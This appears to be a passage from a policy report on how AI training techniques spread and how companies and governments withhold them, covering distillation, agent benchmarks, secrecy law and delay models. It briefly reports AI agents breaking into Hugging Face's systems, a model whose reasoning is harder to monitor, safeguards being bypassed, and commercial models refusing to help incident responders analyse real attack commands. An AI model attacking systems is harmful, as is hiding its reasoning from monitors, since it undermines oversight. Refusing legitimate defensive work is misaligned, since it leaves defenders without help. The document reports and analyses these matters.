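The agencies say that StepFun used answers from Claude and GPT models to improve the coding skills of Step 4, a later model than Step 3.5 Flash. If this is true, it also affects how much a published training report can be relied on, because a developer can describe its methods in great detail and still omit where some of its data came from. A team that followed such a report exactly would get worse results than the developer did and might blame its own engineers.

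Sources disagree about how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the companies' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, summarised by The Straits Times, shows that distillation has become common in Chinese industry, but not how much it contributed to the best models.

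A better test is what happens when a follower loses access to other companies' models. Z.AI planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who blames the delay partly on improved safeguards against distillation. If the source is right, Z.AI depended on answers from other companies' models and could not quickly replace them.

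This is one source's account of one model, and the source also expected new American limits on computing in overseas data centres to cause further delay. Z.AI released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, the same week. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told VOA that he expected the opposite pattern, with the loss of distillation first slowing the updates between large models, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use distilled data most directly.

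### How much of the capability arrives

DeepSeek's own experiment with R1 avoids the uncertainty about who copied what. The company trained Qwen models of four sizes on R1's answers and published the results. Epoch AI compares them on the AIME mathematics competition, on MATH, a collection of easier competition problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
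|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student almost matched its teacher on the easier mathematics but scored about 24 points lower on AIME and 22 points lower on GPQA. GPQA offers four choices per question, so guessing would score 25%, and the smallest student scored only nine points above that. The table makes the larger students look closer in size to R1 than they are, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total.

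The savings in compute vary just as much. Compared with ordinary pretraining, distillation cut the compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by a factor of a hundred or more. Epoch AI therefore distrusts estimates based on one test and looks for cases in which the student model kept a wide range of abilities. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on the benefit of distillation in that case, because other improvements also contributed. OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini, probably also a distilled model, comes close to GPT-5 in ordinary use, where people preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI's small models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

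Distillation therefore works best for someone who wants a narrow skill and can accept losing others. A company competing for customers needs a broad range of abilities, but a group seeking one dangerous capability may not. How much distillation undermines secrecy depends on the skill. A high score on the MATH benchmark is easy to copy, but planning a long attack on a computer network may be more like the hard problems that the small student models failed.

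A teacher model that refuses to write attack code gives the student model none to learn from. This protection is incomplete because the student can still learn general programming and planning, which attackers also need. Anthropic adds that companies that copy a model this way are unlikely to copy its safeguards.

Distillation alone also doesn't produce a model that reasons well across many kinds of tasks. Epoch AI expects followers to need their own reinforcement learning, including the task environments and software for it, because a model has to learn partly from its own mistakes. The teacher model's answers don't contain the know-how for this. In November 2024, about two months after the first version of OpenAI's o1 came out, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a paper describing how they had trained a Qwen model on o1's answers. They warned that relying heavily on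 distillation could, over time, leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

The channel also closes if the leader does not sell the model. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had recorded campaigns by seven Chinese developers, all against models that anyone could buy. It had recorded none against Mythos, which was not available to the general public.

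### AI agents as a source of know-how

The accused companies reportedly used Claude for engineering and research as well as for answers to train on. NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and improve its own software. According to Exame, Anthropic claims that Alibaba used Claude for research into reinforcement learning and network design. In such work, the model supplies engineering know-how directly. An AI agent, a model that plans, runs programs and responds to the results, might do such work without much human help.

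In 2025 researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh tested whether agents could rebuild known improvements in training. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used the nanoGPT contest, whose participants had cut the training time on one eight-chip machine from 45 minutes to under 3. Each of the 19 tasks gave an agent the program behind one record and asked it to match the next. In some runs the agent also got hints, which described the change as pseudocode (a program outline in half-ordinary language), as a prose description or as a short scientific paper. The score was the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered:

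share recovered = (old record's time − agent's time) ÷ (old record's time − new record's time)

If the record had fallen from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9, it would score 50%.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. Even with all three hints, the best result, from OpenAI's o3-mini, was 46%. Across different ways of organising its search, o3-mini recovered 40–43% with pseudocode but only 12–25% with the paper-style hint. For these agents, a description like the ones companies publish was much less useful than an outline of the code, which companies are more likely to withhold.

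More information sometimes lowered the models' scores. DeepSeek's R1 usually did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and broke the program. One record depended on a software module that may have been too new for the models to have seen in training, and scores for that record fell slightly when the researchers supplied instructions for the module.

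The agents had particular trouble building on their own work. In most tests they started each task from a correct human program. When o3-mini started from its own previous attempt instead, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, about 20% of the second and none of the third. A follower that rebuilds a whole training process faces the same difficulty, because each new technique has to work with all the earlier ones.

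These models date from early 2025, and newer ones are far more capable. Anthropic tests its models by asking them to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The company reports that the speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A model that can do this can probably implement a few lines of pseudocode with little help.

The task is still easier than rebuilding a secret method. The model starts from a working program and can quickly measure whether a change made it faster. A follower trying to reproduce a rival's data recipe has no such program and may need a costly training run to test a guess. METR found no clear acceleration in the nanoGPT records, which are a useful check on Anthropic's figures. However, human experts had already removed most of the obvious waste from the nanoGPT program, so an agent may have had less left to find than in Anthropic's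 test.

### Whether agents help followers or leaders more

Agents could help a follower most where it lacks experienced people. Missing training code, for example, delayed EleutherAI much longer than it delayed Meta's more experienced engineers. If an agent could supply that experience, a small group's delay might shrink towards Meta's. A company that sold access to such an agent could then be selling rivals some of what is now tacit knowledge, even if it kept its own staff and documents secure.

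But a follower's agents still need chips to run experiments, and they cannot look up the results of another company's large training runs. They are most useful for finding faults that show up in small tests. The dying experts in StepFun's model would have been harder for them to find, because StepFun's engineers discovered the problem with detailed measurements from large runs.

Epoch AI points out that the leading companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their research than followers can. In April 2026 it judged the effect to be perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected it to grow within a few years. A leader can also use a new model before anyone outside can buy it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Its agents can search the company's records of past experiments, including the failed ones. If such agents speed up research, the leader finds new techniques faster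 than followers can rebuild the old ones, and its lead grows even if each technique stays secret no longer than before.

Private agents may put the leader further ahead at the frontier while publicly available agents reduce the skill others need to reach a fixed level of capability. For dangerous capabilities, the second effect matters more, and it depends on which agents outsiders can get. A company can close the account of a customer who uses its agent to build a dangerous model, but it cannot recall an open-weight agent people have already downloaded.

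## Ways of withholding techniques, and what they cost

A developer can withhold a technique by leaving it out of a report. A government can forbid people to publish the technique, or even to work on it. The table lists the measures from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | Who applies it | Channel it narrows | Does it reach tacit knowledge? | In use in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports without training details | company | publication | no | yes, widely |
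| Review and embargo of papers | company | publication | no | yes, reportedly at Google DeepMind |
| Compartments and security levels | company | theft, conversation, hiring | partly, since fewer people acquire it | yes |
| Trade-secret law | courts | theft | hardly | yes |
| Non-compete clauses | company, where courts enforce them | hiring | yes, for a limited time | in some places, not California |
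| Export controls | government | transfers to foreigners | in principle | for chips and one model, not for training methods as such |
| Secrecy orders | government | patents | no | yes, but not known for training methods |
| Classification | government | publication, conversation, hiring | partly | for government work only |
| Treaty limits on research | states | publication, rediscovery | yes, since engineers stop practising | no, only proposed |

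None of these measures stops distillation while a company goes on selling its model to the people who copy it.

### What companies leave out

AI companies used to attract academics by promising that they could keep publishing, as Albergotti (2024) recounts in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*. After ChatGPT's success, the top companies asked employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, contains nothing about the model's size, training data or training method. The company cited competition and safety, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time.

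Leading AI companies now routinely withhold details of how they train their models. Secure Privacy, a software vendor summarising Stanford's 2026 AI Index, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose what training data they used, how many parameters the model has or how long training took for several of their largest systems. It adds that the average score in a yearly index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. Part of the fall may be because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used new questions and a different set of companies. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also names OpenAI, Google and xAI among six companies that scored nothing on information about the model itself. Anthropic rose from fifth to second among the six companies that appear in all three editions, but the index covers more than training methods,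 and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as opaque about training data and training compute.

A developer can also publish part of a technique. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) ranks what researchers release from least to most helpful to an imitator: a bare idea, a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. An imitator needs more skill when researchers share less. The order may depend on who is reading. Hagendorff ranks pseudocode below a detailed paper, but the AI agents in the nanoGPT experiments got much further with pseudocode than with a short paper.

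Google DeepMind also delays papers. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today, according to the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

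By this account, the review protects Google's commercial position. Hagendorff had proposed that reviewers instead ask how large and imminent the harm is and how much skill it takes to cause it. The two approaches overlap, because a method that helps any competitor also helps a dangerous one. But a commercial review might pass a paper on automated hacking if no competitor could profit from it.

The rules may also push researchers towards competitors, who then gain their tacit knowledge. The data firm Zeki Data counted about twelve arrivals for every departure among DeepMind's researchers and engineers in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Zeki's founder told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, but current and former staff also mentioned money, low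 morale and the prospect of shares in companies about to go public. Anthropic, which also keeps its training methods secret, had 22 arrivals for every departure in 2025. Secrecy evidently did not stop researchers from joining it, although a fast-growing company will have a high ratio anyway.

### Compartments and security levels

OpenAI restricts information about projects to compartments it calls "tents". Only employees admitted to the o1 project could discuss it with its developers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which draws on the *Financial Times*. OpenAI also uses biometric access controls and keeps internal systems offline unless someone approves a connection. It reportedly sped up this work after DeepSeek released R1 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). However, OpenAI's complaint against DeepSeek was about distillation, which none of these measures prevents.

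Compartments limit the spread of tacit knowledge, because people who leave cannot take experience they never had. An engineer who worked only on the data cannot tell a new employer how the reinforcement learning failed. But people inside a compartment can still leave with everything they learned there.

Companies have thought harder about protecting weights than about protecting methods. In 2024 RAND defined five security levels for weights, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The large size of weights helps protect them. Those of Step 3.5 Flash take up almost 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a company can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves its network. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced such limits. These limits don't stop the theft of a training method, because a method can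 be short enough to send in a text message, as the fix for StepFun's optimizer is.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue anyone who obtains or uses it improperly. American law allows anyone to discover the same thing independently, so the owner cannot use it to stop a rival's engineers from finding a method by experiment.

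Lawyers told Schliep (2026) of Law360 that AI companies are turning to trade-secret lawsuits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other protections. But the law does little to stop rivals from hiring those engineers. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged that OpenAI induced anyone to steal, or that the recruits used stolen secrets in their new jobs, as Brittain (2026) reports in *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*.

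In June she dismissed an amended version for good. She ruled that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The litigator Sarah Tishler, quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, says that even downloaded files are not enough for a claim against the new employer unless it received and used the secrets. Both rulings concerned only what xAI had alleged, so no trial has examined what the recruits passed on.

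A company also has to tell the court exactly what its secret is. In an article on Mondaq, the consultancy Ankura argues that this is hardest for some of the most valuable knowledge, such as which approaches a team abandoned and why. To prove that a rival benefited, the company must describe the failures in detail, which may teach them to the rival. Courts can reduce this risk by sealing the documents. Ankura, which sells advice on trade-secret risk, recommends keeping a written log of everything the team tried and rejected. The log gives the company something definite to protect, but it also puts knowledge that existed only in people's heads into a file that a thief can copy.

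Secrets can also lose their value without leaking. In September 2026 a Texas appeals court ruled in a dispute between CreateAI, which had once developed autonomous trucks, and Bot Auto, a company founded by CreateAI's former chief executive. CreateAI had paid people to label objects in images from thousands of miles of driving, and it claimed its labelling system as a trade secret. It needed the labels to train several convolutional networks, an older design often used for images. Bot Auto used a single transformer, which required far less labelling. The court found evidence that CreateAI's labelling rules were of little use to a system like Bot Auto's (Brown, 2026, *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*).

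The court was reviewing a judge's refusal to grant a temporary injunction and relied on other grounds too, so the case sets no general rule about obsolete secrets. But in this case a change in the network made years of work on the data much less valuable, so data recipes may not stay valuable longer than network designs.

### Non-compete clauses and travel limits

A non-compete clause keeps an employee's tacit knowledge from rivals by barring the employee from joining them for some time after leaving. Nearly all such clauses have been unenforceable since the nineteenth century in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. British courts enforce clauses they consider reasonable, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind employees in London had to wait up to a year before joining a rival. A year is longer than most of the replication lags since 2019.

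China reportedly restricts people's movements more directly. The Decoder says the authorities advised AI specialists to avoid the United States and allied countries unless a trip was absolutely necessary, and that DeepSeek's employees had to hand in their passports. This makes it harder for foreign companies to recruit the employees, but it also takes away their freedom to travel and limits what they can learn abroad.

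### Export controls

American export law covers technology as well as goods. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California can count as an export to that person's country, so the law could in principle restrict tacit knowledge. But it generally exempts published information, and the government has used it mainly to restrict chip exports, not methods of training language models.

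In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to model weights. Its rule required a licence to send a closed model's weights anywhere in the world if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. King & Spalding adds that the rule exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration said it would rescind it and not enforce it. Even if enforced, the rule would have restricted only finished models, and engineers could still have published or discussed how they trained them.

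In June 2026 the Trump administration went further when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. The department cited reports that users could get around the safeguards and generate cybersecurity threats, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to claim that giving someone access to a model counts as an export. The order withheld a finished model rather than a technique, but it would also make it harder for foreign followers to distill the model.

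### Secrecy imposed by the state

Since 1951 the US government has been able to order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency finds that disclosure would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. The procedure normally begins with a patent application, so it does not affect a company that keeps its training method secret instead of applying for a patent.

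Classification is stricter, because people with access must keep what they know secret even after they change jobs. It normally applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons data are an exception, since American law treats them as secret from the moment someone creates them. To classify a company's training methods, the government would have to bring the work under its control or change the law. One way to do this would be the national project that Barnett and Scher describe, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and tries to control its development worldwide.

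Barnett and Scher oppose such a project and want an international halt to frontier development. A halt that only limited training compute would weaken as methods improved. Suppose a treaty capped training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, a run at the cap could after two years match one that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. Methods would probably improve more slowly under a halt, because developers could run fewer large experiments, but the cap would still lose some of its effect.

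A draft treaty from researchers at MIRI (November 2025) combines limits on training with a ban on research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The ban would affect tacit knowledge more than any other measure, because engineers can't gain experience with methods they aren't allowed to try. But it would be very hard to enforce, since Barnett's catalogue of pretraining innovations suggests that much of this research needs few chips.

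In the United States, a law against publishing algorithmic research would probably conflict with the First Amendment. Courts are especially reluctant to let the government stop a publication in advance, although a judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979. The closest precedent for AI is Daniel Bernstein's challenge to rules that required him to get an export licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program online. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the code was protected speech and the licensing system was unconstitutional. The appeals court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the question remains open.

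This obstacle affects restrictions on people who want to publish, such as academics and open-weight developers. A company that wants to keep its techniques secret does not need a court's permission, and may even appeal to free speech to protect them, as xAI did when it challenged a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, a district court upheld the law's main requirements, but the case continues.

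### Less outside scrutiny

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their findings independently. But in private talks both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They feared that the reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside the companies would take knowledge to rivals. The second fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who spends months with engineers learns in much the same way as a new employee. One proposal would prevent evaluators from working inside two companies at once, which would protect secrets but make it harder to compare safety practices across companies.

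Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts only confidential information, does not seek approval over the full text, and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the data. OpenAI then redacted nonpublic information from their report. The two organisations stood by their conclusions and praised the access they eventually got. But they said that their wish not to deter companies from inviting evaluators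 after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

Evaluators could scrutinize a company's methods in confidence and publish only their conclusions. That would keep most techniques secret, but the public would have to trust evaluators whom the company selects and can refuse to invite back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access comes at a cost. A regulator with a legal right of access would be in a stronger position. But neither arrangement would give other researchers enough detail to repeat the work.

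### Can companies share safety work and withhold the rest?

If companies keep safety methods secret, their competitors may build equally capable models without them. Companies could avoid this by publishing safety research and withholding everything that mainly makes models more capable. Some research is easy to sort this way. StepFun's schedule for traffic between chips saves time but is of little use in judging whether a model is dangerous. A test that detects whether a model deceives its users clearly helps safety, and publishing it would reveal little about how to train a strong model.

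Companies sometimes withhold even findings that users and evaluators need and that would teach a rival little about training. Former DeepMind researchers said the company held back work that showed weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Commercial interest is enough to explain why a company would withhold such findings.

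Other techniques serve both purposes. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better, so that the systems could pursue goals that are hard to write as a formula. The approach later helped turn base models into useful assistants such as ChatGPT. Keeping it secret because of its commercial value would have denied other developers an important safety method, but publishing it also helped them build better products.

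GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, may be a harder case. It reportedly uses a method called recurrent depth, which makes reasoning more efficient because the model does not write all of it out in human language. OpenAI said that it could monitor Astra less well than the previous model, according to *Caution*, an opinion piece in Mint. To judge this risk, outsiders need to know how much of the reasoning no longer appears as text and what the network does instead. A rival would need many of the same details to copy the method. OpenAI could disclose that monitoring has become harder without explaining the design, but then outsiders could not easily check how serious the problem is or develop a remedy.

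Companies can publish tests, incidents and known weaknesses without revealing much about training, but when a safety question concerns the training method itself, they often cannot discuss it publicly without revealing the method. They could share such methods confidentially with the other companies that develop the most capable models, but this would leave out academics and most open-weight developers. Competition authorities might also object if the companies used the arrangement to coordinate on other matters.

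### Slower research and concentrated power

Compartments can slow research because a team may repeat an experiment that another team has already seen fail. Most of the compute at AI companies goes to experiments, so this repetition could be expensive. Faults that involve several parts of a system, such as the interaction between the router and the experts, could also be harder to find. No one has published measurements of these losses. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* says that private research has slowed the exchange of ideas across the field that helped AI grow.

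Someone who wants to delay dangerous capabilities may welcome slower research by the leader, because it gives the world more time before a new capability first appears. But compartments can also slow the leader's safety researchers. And if followers keep sharing their results openly, the leader loses some of its lead, which leaves less time between its first dangerous model and a follower's.

Secrecy also concentrates power. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned in 2024 that without large-scale public computing, a handful of organisations would end up with knowledge they could not easily publish, Albergotti reports. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as high if governments continue to intervene only lightly in private AI development, and as low under a US national project. But they rate the risk that the world gets stuck under bad values or an authoritarian regime as medium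 in the first case and high in the second. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they describe the trade-off well, because keeping dangerous knowledge from criminals can mean leaving it to a government that nobody can restrain.

Clark's remedy is publicly funded computing for academics. It would let more people study advanced models and check companies' claims about them. It would also let more people rediscover the methods that companies withhold, and academics usually publish what they find.

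## How much delay withholding buys, and for whom

Suppose one of these measures works, and a leader keeps a technique with a compute factor of k to itself. To match the leader's result, a follower needs k times as much effective compute from other sources. It can get there without learning the secret, because it keeps buying chips and picking up other methods. If its effective compute grows G-fold a year, it has G^t times as much after t years. It has made up for the missing technique when G^t = k, so the delay in years is:

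delay = ln k ÷ ln G

| Follower's yearly growth (G) | Delay if k = 3 | Delay if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 5 months | 10 months |
| 5-fold | 8 months | 17 months |

The Chinchilla result gave roughly a threefold gain, and early reasoning models gave a tenfold gain on hard questions, by one estimate. The growth rates are only illustrative. Fifteenfold annual growth could come from training compute growing fivefold and methods becoming three times as efficient each year.

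Because delay grows with the logarithm of the factor, a technique with a factor of 100 delays a follower only twice as long as one with a factor of 10. Delays from separate techniques add up if the techniques don't overlap. Withholding both a threefold and a tenfold technique would then delay the faster-growing follower by about 15 months.

### Withholding also slows the follower's growth

The formula treats G as fixed, but G depends partly on methods the follower learns from others. One company hiding one technique hardly changes G. If every leader hid everything and the follower discovered nothing itself, its methods would stop improving, and G would fall from 15 to 5. The same tenfold technique would then delay the follower by 17 months instead of 10. Real followers do their own research, so their delay would fall somewhere in between. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on how cheaper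 models catch up with the frontier, accepts that proprietary methods could slow this catch-up substantially, but concludes that smaller developers still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops altogether.

How much a follower depends on the leader is therefore an important number, and nobody has measured it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, the knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up after:

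catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If u is 3.9, about 80% of the follower's progress at that point comes from diffusion, and a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

In Gan's full model, research speeds up as compute grows and models improve. Halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which stands in for limits on chips, adds only 1.3 months. These figures describe a scenario, since Gan took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and inferred the role of diffusion from those two numbers.

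### When the secret gets out first

A follower may learn the technique before it has outgrown the need for it. Suppose it could do so in five ways, each with a constant chance per unit of time:

| Channel | Rate per year | Average wait if this were the only channel |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 1.0 | 12 months |
| Hiring | 0.75 | 16 months |
| Rediscovery | 0.5 | 24 months |
| Theft | 0.5 | 24 months |
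| Inference from the product | 0.25 | 48 months |

If the channels are independent, their rates add, and the average time until the technique reaches the follower is one divided by the sum. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses the same rule for the ways outsiders obtain a substitute for a withheld model. The invented rates above add up to 3.0 a year, for an average of 4 months. If the leader stops publication completely, the sum falls to 2.0 and the average rises to 6 months. Even if the leader also closed the hiring, theft and inference channels, the follower would still rediscover the technique in 24 months on average.

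Some secrets last much longer than the average. About 5% of techniques are still secret after a year if the total rate is 3.0, and about 14% if it is 2.0.

The two calculations have to be combined, because the delay ends when the follower learns the technique or grows enough not to need it, whichever comes first. For a technique that gives a tenfold gain and a follower that grows 15-fold a year, including the five channels cuts the average delay from 10 months to 3.7. Closing the publication channel raises it to 4.9 months, so that measure adds little more than one month instead of the apparent two. These figures leave out the time the follower needs to train a model with the technique.

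The channels are often not independent, which can make the delay longer or shorter. A successful product, for example, can lead rivals to hire, experiment and steal more at the same time. If all the waiting times rise and fall together, having five channels helps the follower little more than having only the fastest one. In the extreme case, the average delay is 12 months instead of 4.

Rivals may also respond when a channel closes. If the end of publication led them to recruit harder, and the hiring rate rose from 0.75 to 1.25, the average delay would be 4.8 months instead of 6. Commey's model assumes there are no linked efforts of this kind and no common causes.

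Finally, a follower may need two channels together, since a stolen file may be useless without a recruit who knows how to apply it. At the rates above, a follower that can use either channel alone waits about 10 months on average, while one that needs both waits about 30. For techniques that rely heavily on tacit knowledge, blocking either channel could therefore add much more delay than the simple sum suggests.

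### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper to reach

Methods matter more for reaching a fixed level of capability than for leading the field. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect improves the performance that every actor, including the leader, can get for the same money. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, by which time large developers had moved on to harder tasks.

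The delay formula also applies to a shortage of chips. If an actor has a hundredth of the leader's compute and both grow 15-fold a year, the actor reaches each capability about 20 months after the leader. If both grow only fivefold a year, the leader is still a hundred times ahead, but the delay is about 34 months.

A capability becomes dangerous at a fixed level of performance. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's network remains dangerous even when a better model exists, although a defender may be able to use the better one. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the developers with the most compute and then spread to actors with less and less.

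A withheld technique may matter less to a small actor, since some techniques save proportionally more compute in larger runs. One such technique might cut the compute needed by a factor of ten for the leader but only two for someone training a small model. Withholding it would delay a large rival but hardly affect the small actor.

### Whether attackers or defenders wait longer

A delay makes people safer only if it holds back attackers more than the people who protect against them. Commey's model compares two groups that lack access to a withheld model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, obtain a substitute at a rate λ_S, and defenders at a rate λ_D. Each group's access is the time during which it has the capability, with later years discounted at a rate ρ:

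access = λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

This expression rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In Commey's example, adversaries take 12.6 months on average to find a substitute and defenders take 17. After a year of restriction, adversaries have a 39% chance of still lacking the capability, and defenders have a 50% chance. Immediate release would therefore have added more to defenders' capability than to adversaries', if both groups can make equal use of it.

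The result doesn't show that the developer should have released the model. A release also helps opportunistic attackers, who gain nearly all of the capability from it because they have almost no other way to get it. The ranking of the two groups also reverses if the adversaries are slow and the defenders fast. Commey calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders early access in 31%, and permanent control in 18%. The share for permanent control varied from 8% to 32% when the ranges of the assumptions changed, so these percentages reflect the chosen ranges more than real-world conditions.

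The comparison of rates applies to techniques as well as models, but the groups are different. A technique is useful only to those who train models, and most hospitals, banks and maintainers of open-source software don't. They lose little directly if a leading developer hides a training method but sells them the model. They lose indirectly, because withholding slows down the open-weight developers they depend on when commercial models refuse to help. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company's response team first tried commercial models, which refused to process the real attack commands. The team completed the analysis on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself.

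Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* what decides whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. For attackers, they look at two things:

- whether the attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another
- whether they can understand and apply it, which depends on their skill and on how much else they need.

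The same questions apply to defenders, along with three more: how many people would start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how expensive it is to put in place everywhere.

Software flaws are often easy to fix. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and an automatic update installs it on millions of machines. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are also hard to fix, because they exploit social habits. For example, criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone relied on people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch.

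Training techniques seem to favour attackers more clearly than most AI research does. The changes in DAPO help anyone who wants a model that reasons better, but they do little to help anyone block an attack by such a model. A defender benefits mainly by training a better model too. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not base the decision to publish on the expectation that another team will soon publish the same thing, and should instead consider what would happen if the whole field followed the same rule. This is a sound way to design a common policy, but a company deciding alone still has to expect others to publish.

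### A rival laboratory, a state and a small group

Publication helps actors most when they have enough skill to use a result but not enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Withholding delays these actors most, so its effect depends on how skilled a follower is.

A rival laboratory with many chips and experienced engineers is near the top of the zone or above it. It would discover many techniques itself and can hire the leader's staff. The top row of the first table fits it best, and leaks shorten the delay further, so keeping a single technique secret probably delays the rival by a few months at most. That delay may do little for safety if the rival is as careful as the leader, and it could do harm if the rival is more careful.

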